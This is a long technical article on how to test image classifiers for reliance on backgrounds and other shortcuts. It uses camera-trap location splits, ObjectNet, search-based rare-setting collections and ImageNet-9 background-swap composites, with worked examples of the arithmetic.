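# Testing image classifiers on new backgrounds and unseen breeds

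## Why a standard test set cannot show what a classifier has learned

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Its developers train it on examples rather than writing rules for telling the two apart. They collect photographs, label each one correctly, and adjust the parameters of a neural network until its answers on those photographs are mostly right. The usual procedure, called standard training or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all the training images, with no special treatment for any set of them.

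A large network can memorise its training photographs, so its accuracy on them is poor evidence of how well it will classify others. Developers therefore shuffle their photographs before training and hold some back as a test set. Accuracy on these held-out images is the classifier's ordinary accuracy (in-distribution accuracy in the literature). Most benchmark results in image recognition are ordinary accuracies.

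Because of the shuffle, both parts are samples from the same source, so the score on the held-out part is a fair estimate of the score on further images from that source. The shuffle also reproduces the collection's accidental patterns in the test set. If 95% of the cow photographs show grass, about 95% of those in the test set will too. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of handwritten digits. The original NIST images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the popular MNIST set mixed them so that the training and test parts would have similar blends of writers. That mixing discards the record of how the images change from one writer to the next, which is needed to tell a stable regularity from an accidental one.

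### Regularities in image collections

Image collections differ in ways their makers did not intend, and a classifier can learn these differences. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 training images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a simple classifier to name the collection each image came from. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of this is unsurprising, since one collection contained street scenes and another contained single objects. But when they used only cropped images of cars from five collections, accuracy was still 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection had many side views of cars, and another had many racing cars.

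Larger collections have not removed the problem. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with three huge collections gathered from the web. A modern network correctly named the source collection for 84.7% of held-out images (guessing gives 33.3%), and a very small network, with about 7,000 parameters, reached 72.4%. As a control, they drew several pretend collections from a single real one. The network could then only memorise individual images, and the task soon became too hard as the number of images grew.

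These experiments trained a network to tell collections apart, so they do not prove that a network trained to name objects would use the differences between them. Liu and He came closer to testing this with a network they trained without collection labels. They froze it and trained one added linear layer to identify the collection. The layer was right about 78% of the time, so the network had already learned information that distinguishes the collections.

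Torralba and Efros also trained classifiers to find images containing cars, using one of six collections at a time. They scored them by average precision, which is high when the images with cars rank above those without. The mean score was 53.4 on the collection used for training and 27.5 on the others. This large fall has several possible causes, including different habits among photographers, different labelling conventions and a different stock of images without cars. Scores could even rise on other collections. Classifiers for "person" trained on ImageNet averaged 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on the other collections, because two of those were much easier. Swapping one collection for another changes too much at once to identify what a classifier relies on. A more informative test changes one stated thing. A classifier's shifted accuracy (out-of-distribution accuracy in the literature) is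 its accuracy on test images that differ from the training images in a stated way.

### Shortcuts and why training favours them

The context of an image is everything in it except the object, including the background, lighting, and other objects. A shortcut, which many papers call a spurious feature, is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but is not part of what makes the object that class. Grass behind cows is the standard example. Most shortcuts in object recognition are part of the context.

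*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects failures of this type from across machine learning. In one case, a classifier for pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

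In a small demonstration, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well: they could be sorted by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A score on held-out pictures with the same arrangement cannot show which of these rules the network learned.

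Training cannot separate these rules either, because the average error depends only on the network's answers, not on the feature that produced them. Which rule the network learns depends on its design and the details of its training. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the most common loss function puts little pressure on a network to learn more once it has found a simple predictor, and that the usual optimisation methods tend to favour simple functions. A network's design can also rule out a shortcut. Their demonstration used a fully connected network, but a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken the location shortcut.

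### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The cow example is based on real photographs. For *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona submitted pictures to a commercial tagging service. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues turned the idea into a thought experiment about a classifier for cows and camels, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

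Suppose a collection has 500 images of cows, 95% of them on grass, and 500 images of camels, 95% of them on sand. A group is the set of images that share one label and one context, so there are four groups: 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass. One classifier uses only the ground and labels every image with grass "cow" and every image with sand "camel". A second classifier uses only the animal and is right 90% of the time on either ground.

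| Test set | Animals on their usual ground | Ground-only rule | Animal-reading classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Backgrounds balanced | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Pairing reversed | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The ground-only rule scores highest on the random split, although it contains no information about animals. Images of animals on the wrong ground would expose the rule, but a test set of 200 would include only about ten of them, too few to change the average much.

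The same numbers explain why standard training moves towards the ground. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the probability of a label, given an image, as a product of three terms: one for the core features of the object, one for the attributes that accompany it and one for how common the label is. Take a cow on sand. If the look of the animal favours "cow" by 9 to 1, the sand favours "camel" by 19 to 1 and the two labels are equally common, then the odds of "cow" are

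9 × (1/19) × 1 ≈ 0.47.

That is less than even, so answering "camel" minimises average error. With evidence of these strengths, the ground outweighs the animal whenever they conflict, so the best rule for combining the two gives the same answers as using the ground alone. The strength of the evidence varies in real images, and a large, sharp cow may outweigh the sand while a distant, blurred one does not. But minimising average error still pushes the classifier towards relying on the ground, and this pressure weakens only as the evidence from the animal gets stronger or the animals appear less consistently on their usual ground.

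If every cow in the training images stood on grass, nothing in those images would distinguish the animal from the ground. Torralba and Efros make this point about boats, which nearly always appear on water. They propose training on many images of rivers, lakes and sea without boats.

### Three changes between training and test images

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, give a way to state such changes exactly. They describe each image by a set of attributes, one of which is the label. Training and test sets may differ in how often each combination of attributes occurs, but images with the same combination are drawn from the same distribution in both. For example, images of cows on sand look alike in both sets but may make up a different share of each. Below, y is the label, which is the class the classifier must name, c is the context,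 and s is the subclass, a narrower kind within that class, such as Dalmatian within the superclass "dog".

A test can also use a context c that never appears in training, so that P(c) = 0 in the training images and P(c) > 0 in the test images, as when cows and camels appear in snow. Wiles and colleagues also require the training images to include at least two other contexts, because a classifier trained in a single setting cannot learn that settings vary. This change comes closest to using a classifier somewhere new, such as on photographs from wildlife cameras at new sites. It can show that accuracy depends on familiar surroundings, but not which feature is responsible. On equal numbers of cows and camels, a classifier that used only the ground and treated snow as pale sand would label every animal "camel" and score 50%. A classifier that used the animal but failed in the glare could also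 score 50%.

A test can use only contexts that occur in training but pair them differently with the labels, so that P(c | y) changes between the training and test images. In the cow example, P(grass | cow) goes from 0.95 to 0.5 or 0.05, while P(grass) stays at 0.5. Since both the animals and the backgrounds are familiar, novelty cannot explain a fall in accuracy, and reliance on the pairing becomes the leading explanation. However, the tester must name the context in advance and know its value for each image, so the test can miss shortcuts that nobody thought of. For example, if most of the camels wear a harness in all three test sets, a classifier that detects harnesses will pass.

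**A subclass never seen.** The test set includes a subclass s of class y that was absent from training, so P(s | y) = 0 in training and P(s | y) > 0 in test, while P(y) can stay the same. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) ask in *BREEDS*, for example, whether a classifier that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers will recognize a Dalmatian as a dog. Such a test can show that the classifier learned a narrower class than the label covers. It is weak evidence about whether the classifier relies on backgrounds, because the new breeds may well appear on the same lawns as the old ones, and a classifier that relied on lawns would then do well. A failure does not imply a shortcut either, because the training breeds may have given too little information about what dogs have in common.

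Yang and colleagues group new contexts and new subclasses under "attribute generalization" because both have zero probability in training and positive probability in the test. The algebra is the same for both, but the distinction matters to a tester because only a new subclass changes the object itself.

Real datasets rarely contain only one change between training and test images. Waterbirds, a widely used set in which the background mostly matches the type of bird, has 4,795 training images. The largest group makes up 73.0% of them and the smallest has 56 images. Yang and colleagues therefore class it as combining a changed pairing of background and bird type with unequal numbers of images across backgrounds and across bird types. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test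 sets. Several changes together usually lowered accuracy more than one alone, but when one change was much harder than the rest, the others added little. Because the effects do not simply add up, a tester who changes two things at once cannot work out afterwards how much each one lowered accuracy.

### The label must remain decidable from the object

All three changes make sense only if the object still determines the correct label. Geirhos and colleagues require any shifted test to have a well-defined intended solution. White noise fails this condition as a test for a network trained on photographs, because it has no correct label. Torralba and Efros describe a less obvious failure. If a collection defines "car" as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm could conclude that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car, so an error there would reflect a flaw in the task.

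The condition can also fail for individual images. When the cow is a brown speck on a far hillside, people may be using the pasture too, and moving the speck to a beach removes the only usable evidence. The natural safeguard is to test people on the same task. Santurkar and colleagues showed annotators examples from only the training subclasses, without the class names, then had them sort images of the unseen subclasses. The annotators' accuracy dropped slightly.

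### Whether context is legitimate evidence

One reasonable objection to these tests is that cows do live on grass, so a classifier that uses the grass is using true information, and it is odd to call that a defect. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) report results that support this objection. They trained networks on backgrounds from nine broad ImageNet classes, with the object removed, and the networks still scored around 40–50%, where guessing gives 11%. For roughly 35% of test images, a normally trained network was right on the original but wrong once the object was on a random background. Networks trained on random backgrounds depended less on the background but were less accurate on ordinary photographs. People use context too, and Geirhos and colleagues note that human observers react faster to objects in expected surroundings, though their answers suffer much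 less than a network's when those surroundings are missing.

Context is informative, but it may not stay so. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. In the cow example, let q be the share of animals that stand on their usual ground where the classifier will be used. The ground-only rule then has accuracy q, and the animal-reading classifier has accuracy 0.9. The random split gives the ground-only rule 95% and so ranks it first. That ranking is correct when q is above 0.9 and wrong when q is below 0.9, and the 95% figure is correct only when q = 0.95.

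A shuffled collection gives no evidence of what q will be elsewhere. Keeping images separated by source can help. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another (proportions from Arjovsky and colleagues), the share of cows on grass already varies between sources and will probably vary again.

Even a stable average can hide an unacceptable pattern of errors. At q = 0.95, the ground-only rule makes half as many mistakes as the animal-reading classifier, but it misclassifies every cow on sand and every camel on grass. A farmer counting stock on the usual pasture might accept that, but a coastguard looking for stray cattle on a beach could not use the rule.

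## Testing on photographs from new places and unusual settings

A real photograph of a cow on a beach has natural light, shadows and scale, which a pasted-in cow may lack. A tester can get such photographs by keeping whole places out of the training set, by paying people to take pictures in assigned settings, or by searching existing collections for rare settings. These photographs also tend to differ from the training images in more than their backgrounds, so the tester needs a control set that shows the object in a familiar setting but shares the other differences, such as the same cameras or the same mix of species.

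### Keeping whole places out of training

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which stay in one spot and take pictures when triggered by heat or movement. They suit this kind of test because each camera's background changes little and no photographer chooses when to shoot. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery and colleagues used images from twenty camera traps in the southwestern United States to measure how well a classifier works at a location where none of its training images were taken.

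Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019) reused the same split in *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*. It contains 57,868 photographs in 15 classes, taken by twenty cameras. Nine cameras contribute only test photographs, and one contributes only validation photographs, which developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Photographs taken by the other ten cameras on odd days form a test set for familiar places, and those taken on even days form the training set (13,553 images) and a second validation set.

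The two validation sets have different uses. Validation at familiar cameras shows whether training is working at all, but it can favour a classifier that has memorised their backgrounds. Choosing settings on the nine test cameras would fit the classifier to the places that are supposed to be new. The separate validation camera avoids both problems, but its results are noisy because they reflect only one camera's lighting and species.

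On photographs that contained an animal, the classifier was wrong 19.06% of the time at the ten familiar cameras and 41.04% of the time at the nine new ones. When Beery and colleagues cropped every photograph to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate at new cameras was still more than twice the rate at familiar ones, so scenery outside the box cannot explain the whole difference. A crop still contains some of the ground, and the camera's angle and lighting still affect the animal's appearance.

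#### Why splitting by image leaks

If Beery and colleagues had shuffled the individual photographs, their test set would have contained near-copies of training photographs. A camera trap often takes several frames when something triggers it. Suppose it takes three, and the tester puts each frame into the test set with probability 0.2. The probability that a test frame has at least one frame from the same burst in the training set is

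1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

Keeping all the photographs from a burst in the same set prevents near-copies from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the same background can still appear in both. If one camera photographs mostly raccoons, a classifier can learn to predict "raccoon" from the rocks in that camera's view.

Splitting by date does not solve this either, because animals behave similarly from day to day. Beery, Liu and colleagues found that almost every deer photograph in the familiar-camera test resembled one in the training set, even though the two were taken on different days. The training set had only 44 deer photographs, so the researchers added 100,000 simulated ones. The error on deer at new cameras fell by 39%, while accuracy on deer at familiar cameras got worse. A developer who tested only on familiar cameras would have rejected the simulated photographs, even though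 they helped at new places.

Many classifiers start from a network already trained on ImageNet, which contains animals. To prevent a leak from this earlier training in the same experiments, Beery, Liu and colleagues first removed every animal class from ImageNet. In one experiment they pasted deer onto empty camera-trap photographs, some of which came from the test cameras. They acknowledge that the classifier therefore trained on backgrounds from places that the test treats as new. A tester should keep test places out of every stage of training, including any empty photographs used as backgrounds.

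#### Night, species and the number of cameras

The published Terra Incognita errors combine day and night photographs, so they do not show whether new places are harder by day or by night. This matters because the infrared flash used at night removes colour and often leaves the background dark. *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020) describes night backgrounds as generally uniform from site to site, and its classifiers reached 94% accuracy by day and 98% by night. These results suggest that a change of place may affect daytime photographs more, although the accuracy figures do not come from a test on new cameras.

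The share of night photographs can also differ between the two test sets. Among the deer photographs of Beery, Liu and colleagues, night photographs made up 49% of the training set, 53% of the familiar-camera test and 56% of the new-camera test. A larger difference could make a classifier seem worse in new places when it is only worse at night. Suppose its error is 10% by day and 30% by night at every camera. If night photographs make up 40% of the familiar-camera test and 70% of the new-camera test, its error will be 18% on the first test and 24% on the second.

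The tester can correct for this by dividing the photographs into strata, such as "raccoon, night", and computing

E* = Σ w_k e_k,

where e_k is the error in stratum k at the new cameras and w_k is that stratum's share of the photographs at the familiar cameras. In the example, E* is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%, and the apparent effect disappears. The correction works only for strata present in both sets. The original new-camera sets had no deer at all, so Beery, Liu and colleagues annotated about 16,000 more photographs from 65 further locations, including 6,000 of deer.

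Because photographs from one camera resemble each other, the precision of the score depends mostly on the number of cameras. Suppose accuracy varies between cameras with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the average is then 15/√9 = 5 points with nine cameras and about 2.2 points with 48. Treating 20,000 photographs as independent would instead give about 0.35 points. Testers should therefore publish the accuracy at each camera and resample whole cameras to compute confidence intervals.

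#### iWildCam and WILDS

Later datasets used many more cameras. In *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset*, Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2019) assigned 70 of 143 locations to training, 5 to validation and 68 to testing. All the locations were in the American Southwest, so they had broadly the same animals. The classifier only had to decide whether a photograph contained an animal. A baseline network was right 74.1% of the time, and the winning entry in a public competition reached 93.4% on half of the test data. Up to 5% of the labels may be wrong, which left little room for improvement. The winner also tried removing location-specific information from the network, but this did not improve the result.

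The next competition also changed the region. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Morris and Perona, 2019) has training photographs from the Southwest and test photographs from 100 locations in Idaho. Only three of the eight Idaho classes (deer, mountain lion and "empty") also occurred in the southwestern photographs. The baseline was also trained on photographs of Idaho's animals from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife pictures, but its accuracy was only 27.6%. This score reflects the combined effect of new places, new species and a change from hand-held photographs to camera traps.

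*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for real changes between training and test data, includes a version of iWildCam with 182 species. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 129,809 training images from 243 cameras, 8,154 test images from the same cameras and 42,791 test images from 48 others. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) lists another 32 cameras for validation. The main score is macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The F1 score for a species is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the classifier's identifications of that species that are correct and R is the share of that species' photographs that the classifier identifies.

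With standard training, macro F1 was 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones. Three training methods designed for such changes did not improve on that. The mix of species differs a lot between cameras, and *WILDS* suggests that this encourages a classifier to associate particular species with particular places. The differing mix also complicates the comparison between familiar and new cameras, because the score depends on which species the test cameras photographed.

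Published accounts sometimes describe the split differently. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports training images from 323 locations, but in the other accounts 323 is the total for training (243), validation (32) and test (48). The count alone does not show whether this is a slip or a different split, but a published list of the cameras in each set would.

#### From African to American cameras

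In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained classifiers on photographs from the Serengeti in Tanzania and tested them on Terra Incognita. Several were versions of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the web that can match a photograph to class names given as text. With an adapter, a small set of extra layers trained on the Serengeti photographs, CLIP scored 84.77% on held-out Serengeti images but 16.17% on images from the nine cameras that Terra Incognita reserves for testing.

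The background is only one possible cause of this fall. The African set has 46 classes and the American set has 16, and many of the species, cameras and habitats differ between them. Other results from Santamaria and colleagues help narrow down the cause. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the two groups of American cameras.

| Classifier | Camera-trap photographs used in training | Ten "familiar" cameras | Nine "new" cameras |
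|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 39.14 | 34.67 |
| CLIP with adapter | Serengeti | 27.45 | 16.17 |
| CLIP with adapter | Terra Incognita | 79.45 | 69.10 |
| WildCLIP | Serengeti | 41.62 | 37.52 |
| WildCLIP | Terra Incognita | 91.70 | 84.47 |
| WildIng | Serengeti | 50.06 | 39.96 |
| WildIng | Terra Incognita | 84.10 | 75.80 |

The same adapter method reached 69.10% on the nine cameras after training on photographs from the other American cameras, so the photographs are not too hard for it. CLIP also did worse on these nine cameras after training on Serengeti photographs than it did with no camera-trap training.

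In the table, every classifier trained on the Serengeti did worse on the nine test cameras than on the other ten American cameras, although all of them were new to it. Photographs from the nine must therefore be harder for some reason other than newness, such as their species or lighting. Part of the gap that Beery and colleagues found between familiar and new cameras may have the same cause. The table does not show how large that part is, because differences at 40% accuracy and at 80% accuracy are not directly comparable. A tester can check for this problem by taking a classifier trained on neither group of cameras and running it on both.

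Santamaria and colleagues proposed a method called WildIng, in which a second network writes a description of each animal and the classifier compares both the photograph and this text with descriptions of the species. They argue that descriptions of an animal's appearance stay the same from one continent to another. Adding the generated descriptions raised accuracy from 40.32% to 50.06% at the ten cameras but only from 39.11% to 39.96% at the nine. Accuracy also depended heavily on which language model wrote the species descriptions. With Llama instead of ChatGPT, it was 21.31% at the nine cameras.

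#### Separating the changes

*SatoyamaCT* (2026), a set of photographs and video of crop-damaging wildlife in Japan, has separate tests for several changes. One test withholds an entire region, which measures the effect of a new region and a new sensor together because the camera types differed between regions. Another withholds one camera position within a single region and recording type. A third compares daytime colour with night infrared for sika deer alone, so that differences between species cannot affect the result. Even the camera position test changes more than the background, because the species photographed vary clearly between positions.

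Photographs from new places may also differ from the old ones in when they were taken. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) divides each camera's photographs into time intervals; one camera has 15,134 images in 25 intervals. Grass grows and snow falls at familiar cameras too, so a tester who collects photographs at new places next winter should also collect a control set at the old places in the same weeks. Ideally, the control set should match the new set in species and in the proportion of photographs taken at night.

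Cropped copies of both sets make a useful second control. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, recommend finding and cropping the animal before classifying it, since a general animal detector works in many regions. Their detector performed well on snowy pictures from Idaho, although its training data had no camera-trap photographs with snow. But it mistook branches and rocks for animals, so a tester who uses automatic crops should check whether the detector fails more often at the new places.

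### Paying people to photograph objects in assigned settings

Camera traps leave the setting to chance, whereas Barbu, Mayo and colleagues controlled it for *ObjectNet* (2019). They had people photograph household objects in their own homes, following instructions about the room, the object's orientation and the camera's viewpoint. For example, a chair might be photographed on its side in a bathroom. Because the instructions did not follow photographers' usual habits, objects were much less strongly associated with particular rooms and poses than in pictures from the web.

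The result was a test set of 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Its licence forbids developers to fine-tune models on it. On the shared categories, networks trained on ImageNet scored about 40–45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's test images.

Background, rotation, viewpoint and other differences all contribute to this fall. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes that ImageNet pictures often contain one isolated object, while ObjectNet pictures contain several, with more variation in contrast, size and occlusion. A network that answers "table" for a photograph of a banana on a table may have recognised both objects and named the wrong one.

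Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, tested this explanation. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and ran six networks on both the whole photographs and the boxes. Cropping raised accuracy by around 20–30 percentage points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. His scores on whole photographs were lower than the published ones, possibly because he had to write his own code, so his scores on the boxes were only about 10–15 points above the published results. Adding the most favourable gain to the best published result would still leave a gap to ImageNet of at least 15 points. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) later used the same boxes with larger networks and also found a clear improvement.

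Borji's crops show that clutter accounts for part of the fall. They do not show how much of the rest is due to background, pose or viewpoint, and cropping removes most of the background as well as the other objects. The comparison is also uneven, because it is between his scores on cropped ObjectNet pictures and published scores on whole ImageNet pictures. Cropping both sets would be a better control.

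Borji also found mistakes in the labels and some objects that people could hardly identify, including a tennis racket and a shovel. Barbu and colleagues had reported human accuracy of around 95% from a pilot study, but Borji points out that their participants named the objects present in a scene, which is a different task from naming one isolated object.

A tester who commissions new photographs can avoid much of this uncertainty. The same person should photograph the same object with the same phone at least twice, once in its usual room and pose and once with a single thing changed. For example, photographs of a mug upright on a kitchen counter and then upright on a bathroom floor differ mainly in background. Comparing the first photograph with one of the mug upside down on the counter shows the effect of pose. The object should fill a similar share of each picture, and other people should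 name it in every picture before the tester scores any network.

The original fall in accuracy was measured on networks from 2019 and earlier that were trained on ImageNet. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), compared CLIP with an older network that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and the older network 32.6%. By 2022, Yu, Wang and colleagues reported 82.7% on ObjectNet for their model *CoCa*, which scored 86.3% on ImageNet. CoCa's two figures use different lists of classes, so the difference between them does not exactly measure the remaining gap. Part of the rise on ObjectNet comes from better ordinary accuracy, which effective robustness is meant to separate out. ObjectNet's photographs have been public for years, so its licence alone cannot guarantee that a web-trained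 model has never trained on them.

### Finding rare settings in existing collections

Commissioning photographs is slow, so another approach is to search large collections, which already contain some cows on beaches. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, used a collection in which people had labelled many of the objects in each picture. They sorted the pictures of each class into subsets by what else appeared in them, such as "cat with sofa" or "dog with surfboard", and obtained 12,868 subsets across 410 classes.

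They then used the pictures that two subsets share to measure the distance between them. If many pictures of dogs with beds also contain cabinets, those two subsets are close. A tester can use this distance to control how much the test pictures differ from the training pictures. In one experiment, the test pictures showed cats and dogs near shelves. The training pictures of cats stayed the same, while those of dogs included cabinets and beds in one version and boats and surfboards in another. Accuracy tended to fall as the distance between the training and test subsets of dogs increased.

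The accompanying object is only a rough label for the setting. Dogs on surfboards are outdoors, often wet, and smaller in the picture than dogs on beds. A suitable control is a held-out set of dogs from the training subsets that match the test dogs in how large they appear. Testers should also remove pictures that belong to both a training and a test subset, since one photograph can contain a bed and a shelf.

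Search engines offer a wider choice of settings. Zhang, He and colleagues used them to gather more than 200,000 pictures of 80 categories for *NICO++* (2022). All the categories share ten contexts, such as grass, water and dim light, and each category also has ten of its own. Because of the shared contexts, a tester can withhold "water" from training for every category at once, so the classifier doesn't learn to associate water with one of them. However, "dim light" changes the lighting instead of the background, and water usually hides part of an animal's body, so the scores for the separate contexts are more informative than their average.

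Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) also used search engines to build *FOCUS*, a set of about 21,000 pictures of familiar objects in common and uncommon settings, labelled by location, weather and time of day. Popular classifiers did clearly worse in the uncommon settings. The common pictures are a better control than ImageNet's test set because they came from the same kind of search as the uncommon ones. The two groups still differ in other ways, since people may photograph an unusual scene from further away to show how unusual it is, or post an artificial picture of it. CounterAnimal, a later collection, similarly divides photographs of animals by how common their backgrounds are.

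All these methods require someone to name the settings in advance. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead started from features that a network had already learned on ImageNet. They selected the most important features for each class and showed annotators the pictures and image regions that activated each feature most strongly. The annotators judged whether the feature belonged to the object or only appeared alongside it. Of 5,000 class-feature pairs, they judged 630 to be shortcuts.

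The pictures in a class can then be put in order of how strongly they activate its shortcut features. For cows, a picture full of grass would come near the top and a cow on sand near the bottom. For any classifier, the gap for that class is

gap = accuracy on the top pictures − accuracy on the bottom pictures.

Moayeri and colleagues computed these gaps for 89 models. The gaps for individual classes correlated at about 0.69 between models, so one model's gaps explained roughly half of the variation in another's (0.69² ≈ 0.48). They conclude that a model's reliance on shortcuts depends far more on its training images than on how it was trained.

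That explanation is plausible, but the models could also agree partly because they were all tested on the same pictures. If the cows near the bottom of the ranking are partly hidden or badly lit, every classifier will have more trouble with them. Object size can have the opposite effect. A picture with a lot of grass may have a small cow, which makes the top pictures harder and the gap too small. The tester should therefore match the top and bottom pictures for the size and visibility of the object, and have people classify both sets with the surroundings masked. If people also do worse on the bottom pictures, the gap partly reflects how hard the animals are to see.

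## Changing the background and keeping the object

Photographs from new places differ in more than their backgrounds, and editing removes most of the other differences. A tester can cut a dog out of a picture of a lawn, paste the same pixels onto a beach, and compare a classifier's answers on the two pictures. The dog's breed and pose are the same in both, so they cannot explain a change in the answer, but the editing can. A pasted dog may have a ragged outline or float above the sand, and the classifier might misread it on any background. A sound test therefore compares edited pictures that differ only in the kind of background.

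### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao and colleagues made such a test, called ImageNet-9, by merging 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They needed broad classes because too few images in the original classes had a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the object is. Each broad class has 450 test images.

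They cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object's pixels from the rest of the picture. They then checked the test images by hand and discarded those where the cut-out missed the object or kept much of the old background. For other versions they removed the object by blacking it out or by covering the box around it with copies of a strip of the surrounding scene. They chose not to fill the hole with a neural network, because one that had learned that insects sit on flowers might put an insect there.

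The table shows the percentage accuracy of two copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on each of the eight versions. One copy was trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on ImageNet's pictures of the nine classes.

| Version | Object | Background | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged | – | 34.0 |
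| Only-BG-T | covered by tiled background | unchanged | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | – | 55.8 |
| Only-FG | cut out | black | – | 84.1 |
| Mixed-Same | cut out | from the object's own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | cut out | from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Mixed-Next | cut out | from the next class in a fixed order | – | 71.2 |

The ImageNet-trained network scored 96.2% on the originals and 76.3% on composites with a background from a random class. It would be easy to blame the wrong backgrounds for the whole fall of 19.9 points. But the network scored only 82.3% on composites with a background from the object's own class, and these went through the same cutting and pasting. The fall therefore has two parts:

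96.2 − 76.3 = (96.2 − 82.3) + (82.3 − 76.3) = 13.9 + 6.0.

The 13.9-point drop in accuracy occurs with the cutting and pasting. The other 6.0 points are the background gap, which is the accuracy on composites with backgrounds from the object's own class minus the accuracy on those with backgrounds from a random class. With 4,050 test images, the standard error of the gap is about 0.9 points even if we treat the two sets as independent samples, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

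This division is approximate. The nine classes are so broad that a background from the right class can still be wrong for the object, as when a polar bear is pasted onto a savannah from a lion photo. Part of the 13.9 points may therefore reflect lost context. The randomly chosen background class may also match the object's. If it does so one time in nine, the gap for backgrounds that always come from another class would be 6.0 × 9/8 ≈ 6.8 points. A tester who makes new composites can measure the damage from cutting more directly by adding a version in which each object is pasted back onto its own background after the same processing.

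The network trained on the nine classes had a much larger background gap, 14.3 points, mainly because it did better when the background matched (89.9% compared with 82.3% for the other network). The two networks did almost equally well on random-class composites (75.6% and 76.3%, respectively), so the larger gap does not mean that it coped worse with wrong backgrounds. Testers should therefore publish both accuracies along with the gap.

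Xiao and colleagues tried to find out why ImageNet training gives a smaller gap. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images made no noticeable difference, so they left the question open. Training on random-class composites removed the gap (71.3% on same-class composites and 71.5% on random-class ones), but accuracy on the originals was 73.2%, compared with 86.0% after training on unedited pictures. Other researchers also train on composites, such as Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto land and water. Yang and colleagues reuse ImageNet-9 in their benchmark under the name ImageNetBG.

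Scores on background-only pictures can be misleading too. The nine-class network scored 55.8% with silhouettes and 34.0% with rectangles, perhaps because a silhouette shows the object's shape, although it also leaves more of the scene visible. Even a rectangle shows the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures, twice the rate for guessing. The scenery may therefore explain little of the ImageNet-trained network's 17.8%.

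Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the model name the background's class. One insect background misled a network on 52% of the objects from other classes. The 87.5% is a worst case, and a long search can reach such a figure even when misleading backgrounds are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a tester tries 3,600 backgrounds on each object and that each one misleads the network with a probability of 0.06%, independently of the others. The share of objects with at least one misleading background would be

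1 − 0.9994³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88.

A few real backgrounds misled the network often, but most rarely did. The figure matters if someone can choose the scene to fool the classifier, or if one very misleading scene is common where the classifier will be used. It does not predict how often an ordinary change of background will cause an error.

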